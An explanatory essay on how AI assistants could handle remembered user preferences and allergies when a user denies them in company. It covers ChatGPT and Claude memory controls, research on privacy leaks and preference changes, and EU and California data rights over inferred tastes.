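Thezvi quotes an example from OpenAI in which a user asks the model to order chicken pad thai from somewhere nearby. The user has never mentioned an allergy to the model, but an old order confirmation mentions a severe peanut allergy. OpenAI says the model should find a restaurant, tell the user what it noticed, and ask whether to add a note about the allergy. It considers ordering without mentioning the allergy a mistake. It also considers adding the note without asking a mistake, because that shares health information without permission. Thezvi agrees with the principle but finds the example odd, because pad thai normally comes with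 crushed peanuts.

In that example, the user denies nothing and no one else is listening. In a different case, Dana's friends are ordering Thai food through the kitchen speaker. Dana hates fuss and tells them, "I'm not allergic to anything", although her assistant has seen an old order like the one in the example. Asking OpenAI's recommended question aloud would contradict her in front of everyone. The assistant could send it to her phone instead and wait for an answer before placing the order.

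The assistant should check even if it mostly believes her. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the harm of a severe reaction is 1,000 and the annoyance of a phone message is 1. Suppose also that if she is allergic, an order without a note has a 10% chance of causing a reaction. The expected harm of not checking is then 100 times the probability that she is allergic, so the message is worth sending whenever that probability is above 1%. If her denial has lowered it to 5%, because the old order may have been for a guest, checking is still clearly right. If she replies that she has no allergy, the assistant has done what it reasonably can, and the decision is hers.

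Uniformity can still help, but the assistant now has to ask everyone the same questions and give them the same warnings instead of staying silent. It could ask every group that orders food, "Any allergies I should put on the order?" Because it always asks, Dana's friends learn nothing about her from the question, and she gets a chance to change her answer. Similarly, if she takes a blood thinner, tells her friends that she isn't on anything, and asks whether she can take ibuprofen for a headache, the assistant can reply that ibuprofen can cause dangerous bleeding in people on blood thinners. It should give that warning to everyone who asks about ibuprofen, so that Dana gets the information she needs without her friends learning that she takes a blood thinner.

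In an emergency, the assistant should give up discretion altogether. If Dana can't breathe and a friend shouts, "Is she allergic to anything?" the assistant should answer at once, "An old order in her name mentions a severe peanut allergy." It should mention the source so that whoever is treating her can judge how much to rely on the information.

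## What should the assistant remember and act on afterwards?

After Dana denies at dinner that she likes romances, the assistant should remember that she said so without recording it as true. It should also become slightly less confident that she likes them, stop mentioning her taste in front of other people, and wait for her to ask before suggesting another romance. It should make these changes separately, because it will get some of them wrong if it tries to make them all by rewriting one note.

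### Four things a denial could change

For a memory such as "enjoys historical romance", an assistant needs the fact itself, a level of confidence in it, a rule about when it may mention the fact, and a rule about silent use, which means letting the fact shape suggestions without saying so. The table compares four assistants that each change only one of these after the dinner.

| What changes | Next morning, alone: "Something for the train?" | A week later, alone: "Any new romances?" | At the next dinner |
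|---|---|---|---|
| The fact becomes "doesn't read romance" | Thrillers | A romance, perhaps after "I thought you didn't read those" | No romances, but it might repeat the new "fact" to a friend |
| Confidence falls from 80% to 71% | A romance, "since you enjoy them" | A romance | It may announce her taste again |
| It stops mentioning the taste | A romance, with no reason given | A romance | A list that leans towards love stories |
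| It stops using the taste unless she asks | A general mix | A romance | A general mix |

Replacing the original memory with "Dana doesn't read romance" is the worst choice, because the new note is probably false. It also drops the context, so a model that reads it next month can't tell that Dana said it in front of friends who were laughing at airport fiction. A better note is "On Friday, with friends present, Dana said she doesn't read romance." The note should leave out any guess about her motive, because it would be worse for her sister to find "Dana was probably embarrassed" than the original memory.

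Lowering the confidence is accurate but makes almost no practical difference, because 71% is still high enough for most assistants to act on.

When Dana asks for a romance a week later, the assistant can go back to suggesting romances in private, but it should keep the rule against mentioning them in company. Suppose that 50% of people who like romance would ask for one that week when alone, as would 10% of people who don't, perhaps for a relative. Her request then raises the estimated probability that she likes romance from 71% to about 92%. It also shows that she wants romances now, but not that she wants her friends to know.

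### What users can change themselves

OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* describes the controls as of late 2026, though not every account has all of them. If her account has them, Dana can open a summary of what ChatGPT remembers, type a correction, delete an item, or select "Don't mention this again". She can also use a temporary chat, which stays out of her history. On 20 October 2026 OpenAI added locked chats, which open with a four-digit PIN, a fingerprint or a face scan, according to Mint's *ChatGPT adds locked chats feature with PIN and Face ID* (2026).

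| Control | What it does | What it leaves in place | When it suits Dana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction | Changes what ChatGPT remembers | The old chats | The inference is false |
| Deletion | Removes the remembered item | Copies in chats, files and connected apps | The inference is false, or she wants it gone |
| "Don't mention this again" | Reduces future references | The original source | The inference is true but embarrassing |
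| Temporary chat | Creates no memories unless she saves it | Everything ChatGPT already remembers | She is ordering for her mother, or wants no trace in her history |
| Locked chat | Hides the chat and keeps its new memories apart | Whatever ChatGPT remembered before she locked it | The taste is true, and she wants to return to the chat |

Choosing the wrong control can make things worse. If the books were for Dana's mother and Dana selects "Don't mention this again", the assistant keeps the mistaken memory and she is less likely to notice it. If she loves the books but changes the memory to say she doesn't, she is lying to the assistant and will get worse suggestions.

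Even the right control has limits. OpenAI promises only that "Don't mention this again" will reduce references, and doesn't make clear whether the taste can still shape suggestions. Saved memories are separate from chats, so deleting a memory leaves the chat it came from, and a memory can remain after its chat is deleted. To remove forty requests completely, Dana may have to delete the chats one at a time.

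Temporary chats can be misleading too. OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* explains that they can draw on existing memories unless the user picks "Unpersonalized" before the first message. So Dana could open one in front of a friend, expecting no personalization, and still get a romance recommendation. OpenAI may also keep a copy of the chat for up to 30 days for safety purposes.

Locked chats fit her situation best, since OpenAI designed them for people who share a device or hand their phone to someone. In a locked chat, ChatGPT can use what it remembers from ordinary chats, but it doesn't use new messages there to personalise ordinary chats. Locked chats aren't end-to-end encrypted, though, and Engadget's *ChatGPT now lets you lock sensitive chats behind a PIN* warns that resetting the PIN deletes them all.

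Anthropic's Claude has similar controls. *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* describes a memory that users can read, edit and delete topic by topic. Incognito chats stay out of both history and memory, although Anthropic retains them for 30 days by default, according to *Use incognito chats*. Google's Gemini also has temporary chats. When Google let Gemini learn from past chats, it turned the setting on by default, according to *Gemini adds Temporary Chats and new personalization features*.

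Claude doesn't store information about subjects such as health or beliefs unless the user allows it, and OpenAI trains ChatGPT not to remember health details on its own initiative. These defaults may help Paul, the teacher who asked about hangovers, but they don't help Dana, because companies don't class a taste in novels as sensitive. One drawback is that an assistant that avoids storing health details may not remember a peanut allergy.

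### Leaving memory out of group chats

OpenAI took a simpler approach in its group chats, where ChatGPT didn't use anyone's personal memory or make new memories from the conversation. *Introducing group chats in ChatGPT* (2025) announced them as a pilot on 13 November 2025, and OpenAI began offering them worldwide a week later. A user could invite up to 20 people by link.

ChatGPT's group chats lasted less than a year in their original form. From 9 July 2026, users could no longer create or join them, and existing chats were to become read-only later. In *Retiring group chats in ChatGPT*, OpenAI says it wanted to simplify the product and doesn't mention memory, so the closure isn't evidence that the memory policy failed.

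The policy would have worked well for Dana's friends. ChatGPT can't announce a taste it can't see, and because it ignores everyone's memory, her friends can't infer anything from its silence about her. It also can't later treat a face-saving denial as fact in her private chats.

However, the assistant loses useful memories along with the embarrassing ones. It has to ask everyone about allergies every time the group orders Thai food. If Dana really was swearing off romance, her private assistant has no record of it. OpenAI said at the launch that it was exploring finer controls over how memory worked in groups.

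The policy also couldn't protect what was already in the conversation. When a user added someone to an existing chat, ChatGPT copied that chat into a new group, so Dana would have had to check it for romances first. The policy also works only if the assistant can detect a group. That is possible in a group chat, which people join by accepting an invitation, but a kitchen speaker gets no such signal when friends sit down to dinner.

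### Can an assistant keep its memory and still be discreet?

The alternative is to keep the memory and control who hears it. *PrivacyBench* (Mukhopadhyay, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) tested how well five models do this. It used four generated communities with 48 invented people and 31,972 documents, including messages, purchase histories and chats with AI assistants. Some documents contained secrets, each with a list of the people allowed to know it.

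An assistant then answered on behalf of one person, retrieving documents from that person's files before each reply. Another model played an acquaintance and tried to draw out the secret over up to ten rounds. In half of the set-ups the acquaintance asked directly, and in the others it steered the conversation towards the subject.

| | Ordinary instructions | Told to protect secrets |
|---|---|---|
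| Conversations that revealed a secret to the wrong person | 15.8% | 5.1% |
| Conversations that withheld a secret from someone allowed to know it | 36% | 28% |
| Turns in which the system retrieved a secret document with the wrong person present | 62.8% | 62.3% |

Assistants leaked secrets in 15.3% of conversations when the acquaintance steered toward the subject, almost as often as when the acquaintance asked directly (16.3%). Dana's friends might learn her taste from an assistant without asking about it, though the acquaintance in the test was trying to get the secret and her friends aren't. The instruction to protect secrets greatly reduced leaks from most models, but Kimi-K2 leaked more often with it when asked directly (18.1%, up from 14.6%).

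These models are old, and some were small, so current ones may leak less. But Mukhopadhyay and colleagues counted only complete disclosures, so a beach reading list with four love stories on it wouldn't have counted as a leak.

The last row of the table matters most for Dana. The instruction hardly changed how often the secret reached the model, so the model had to withhold it repeatedly. If an assistant handles "Don't mention this again" the same way, by retrieving the taste and telling the model not to bring it up, a single mistake would bring it up again. Filtering out the memory before it reaches the model would be safer.

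*Who Remembers What?* (Wang, Unal and colleagues, November 2026) describes a system that separates private information even earlier, when it writes the memory. The system is built for groups of people who use several AI agents and could benefit from each other's experience. It splits each session's record into a reusable part and a protected part, each handled by a separate writer. Anything from the protected part can go only into the memory of the user whose session it was. Each entry then belongs to one of four scopes: one user with one agent, one user with all agents, one agent with all users, or everyone.

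The researchers tested it with five invented users and seven agents. They planted private facts in the agents' working files, such as a half-filled loan application, and gave the users preferences about how to format documents. The system retained 80–90% of the preferences. At most 0.02% of checks found a planted fact in memory where it didn't belong, while 0.9–4.8%, depending on the version, found one user's preference in another user's memory. Dana's taste is a preference, so the rate for preferences is closer to her case, but the preferences tested, such as date formats, weren't embarrassing.

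The narrowest scope would let Dana keep her romances on her phone and away from the kitchen speaker. In a separate test, users asked for some of their context to stay with one agent. That context still appeared in the memory shown to their other agents in 22% of tasks, compared with 95% without that scope. This is a large improvement, but Dana would probably still find the rate too high.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their system has no scope between one user and all users. Dana couldn't tell it that her sister may know about the romances but her friends may not. The scopes also depend on which account is being used, so they don't change when somebody else walks into the room.

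### Do models notice when a preference changes?

Dana may really have given up romances. If so, the assistant should update its memory, which models aren't very good at doing. Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) simulated six months of conversations for each of 360 users in *HorizonBench*. In their example, a woman who enjoys Socratic discussion becomes a chief executive and then prefers direct advice, but the conversation about her new job doesn't mention the new preference. A model then chooses which of five replies would suit her now. If a preference has changed, one of the wrong replies fits the old preference.

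The best of the 25 models in the main test, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8% of questions correctly, compared with 20% for guessing. When wrong, all 25 models chose the outdated preference more often than if their errors had been spread evenly, but the average was only 29.2% of wrong answers instead of 25%. Accuracy was only 2.7 percentage points lower for changed preferences than for unchanged ones, so most of the difficulty has little to do with change. The whole test was hard because the researchers had kept only questions that five models got wrong without the history.

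In a smaller but more informative test, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon were given only the relevant conversations and answered 200 questions about changed preferences with 27% and 58% accuracy, respectively. When the researchers added one sentence in which the user stated the change, accuracy rose by 22 and 11 points.

A denial is usually a plain statement like that sentence, so it should be easier for a model to pick up than a hint about a new job. But Li and colleagues didn't test denials or any statement made for show. Their simulated users state preferences they really hold, so a model that accepted every new statement would do well on the test but would also record Dana's dinner denial as a change of taste.

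They did find a reason to keep more than a summary. An agent built on the same two models took notes on the conversations, with an instruction to record changed preferences. When it answered from those notes, accuracy fell to 21.5% and 42%, so the notes had lost something that the conversations contained. This is awkward for Dana, because the full record would help the assistant interpret her denial, but it is also the record she would least like her sister to read.

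People's tastes do change. In a 13-week study, 160 people rated six preferences before and after an event they had planned. After 17.5% of the events, between two and five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. Some of this may be noise, since people don't always give the same rating twice, but an assistant shouldn't assume that a denial is insincere.

### The case for and against silent use

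Suppose Dana reads romances and just doesn't want her friends to know. If the assistant includes a good one in her private suggestions, without comment, she gets what she wants without having to ask for it, which may be embarrassing, or explain what she said at dinner. If it ignores months of requests because of that one remark, it takes her more literally than her friends do and gives her worse suggestions.

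But she may have been making a resolution. Suggesting a romance unasked might score 2 if she still wants them, −1 if she never liked them, and −6 if she has resolved to give them up. The 71% chance that she likes romance includes both the first and last cases. With these invented scores, the suggestion does more good than harm only if the chance of a resolution is below about 14%. The assistant has no good way to tell whether it is, so waiting for her to ask is safer. For Paul the penalty would be much larger, because the unrequested suggestion might be an offer of wine.

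The assistant can also expose her by using the preference without mentioning it. Suppose her friends think there is an even chance that she reads romance, and that the assistant fills most of a holiday reading list with love stories for 40% of romance readers and 2% of other people. If such a list appears on the kitchen screen, her friends can be 95% sure that she reads romance. Her taste can also end up in web searches, because OpenAI says that ChatGPT may use remembered details to write them.

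Finally, Dana can't dispute an inference she can't see. ChatGPT may list the chats and memories behind a reply under "Sources", but OpenAI warns that the list may not show every factor and that the memory summary may leave things out. If love stories keep appearing, she can't tell whether the assistant has ignored her denial or they are popular this month.

When Dana is alone on her own account, the assistant would solve this by giving its reason, because she could then correct it. So acting on the preference without saying so is clearly best only if she has told the assistant to keep making the suggestions without explaining them, in which case it is following an instruction.

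### Legal rights over an inferred taste

In the European Union, Dana has some rights over the assistant's guess even if she never told it anything. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines personal data as any information relating to an identifiable person. In *Nowak* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that this includes opinions and assessments, such as an examiner's comments on a candidate's exam script. A stored note that Dana probably enjoys romance is a similar assessment.

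She can therefore ask the company for a copy of it under Article 15, the right of access. This is harder on a shared account, because the copy mustn't harm the rights of others, such as a sister whose requests are mixed in with hers. The GDPR's right to move data to another service is narrower. It covers data a person has provided, and European regulators read it as excluding inferences.

Article 16 gives Dana a right to have inaccurate data corrected, but it is less clear when a guess counts as inaccurate. "Dana likes romance" is inaccurate if she doesn't, while "Dana asked for forty romances" is accurate even if someone else read them. "Dana probably likes romance" may be a fair reading of the evidence even if she hates the books. The court in *Nowak* said that accuracy depends on the purpose of the data, and that a candidate can't use this right to correct wrong answers after the exam.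 Article 16 also lets people complete a record by adding a statement, which would help Dana if the books were for her mother.

Rectification doesn't help if the inference is true and she wants the company to stop using it. She could ask for erasure or, if the company relies on its "legitimate interests" to use the data, object under Article 21. The company must then stop unless it can show compelling reasons to continue. The rules are stricter in the case of the man who says he isn't gay. In 2022 the same court held that data which indirectly reveal sexual orientation count as sensitive, so a company needs explicit consent or another specific exception to use them.

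California's privacy law also defines personal information to include inferences that a business draws to build a profile of someone's preferences. The state's attorney general concluded in 2022 that businesses generally have to disclose these inferences on request, including ones they generate themselves.

ChatGPT users can send such requests through OpenAI's Privacy Portal. BGR's *Here's How To Delete Your Personal Data From ChatGPT* describes a download that includes account details, conversation history and uploaded files, but doesn't mention inferences. Some inferences may never be stored, because a model can work out Dana's taste again from her old chats each time it replies. She would then have no entry to correct, and would have to delete the chats or tell the assistant who the books were for.
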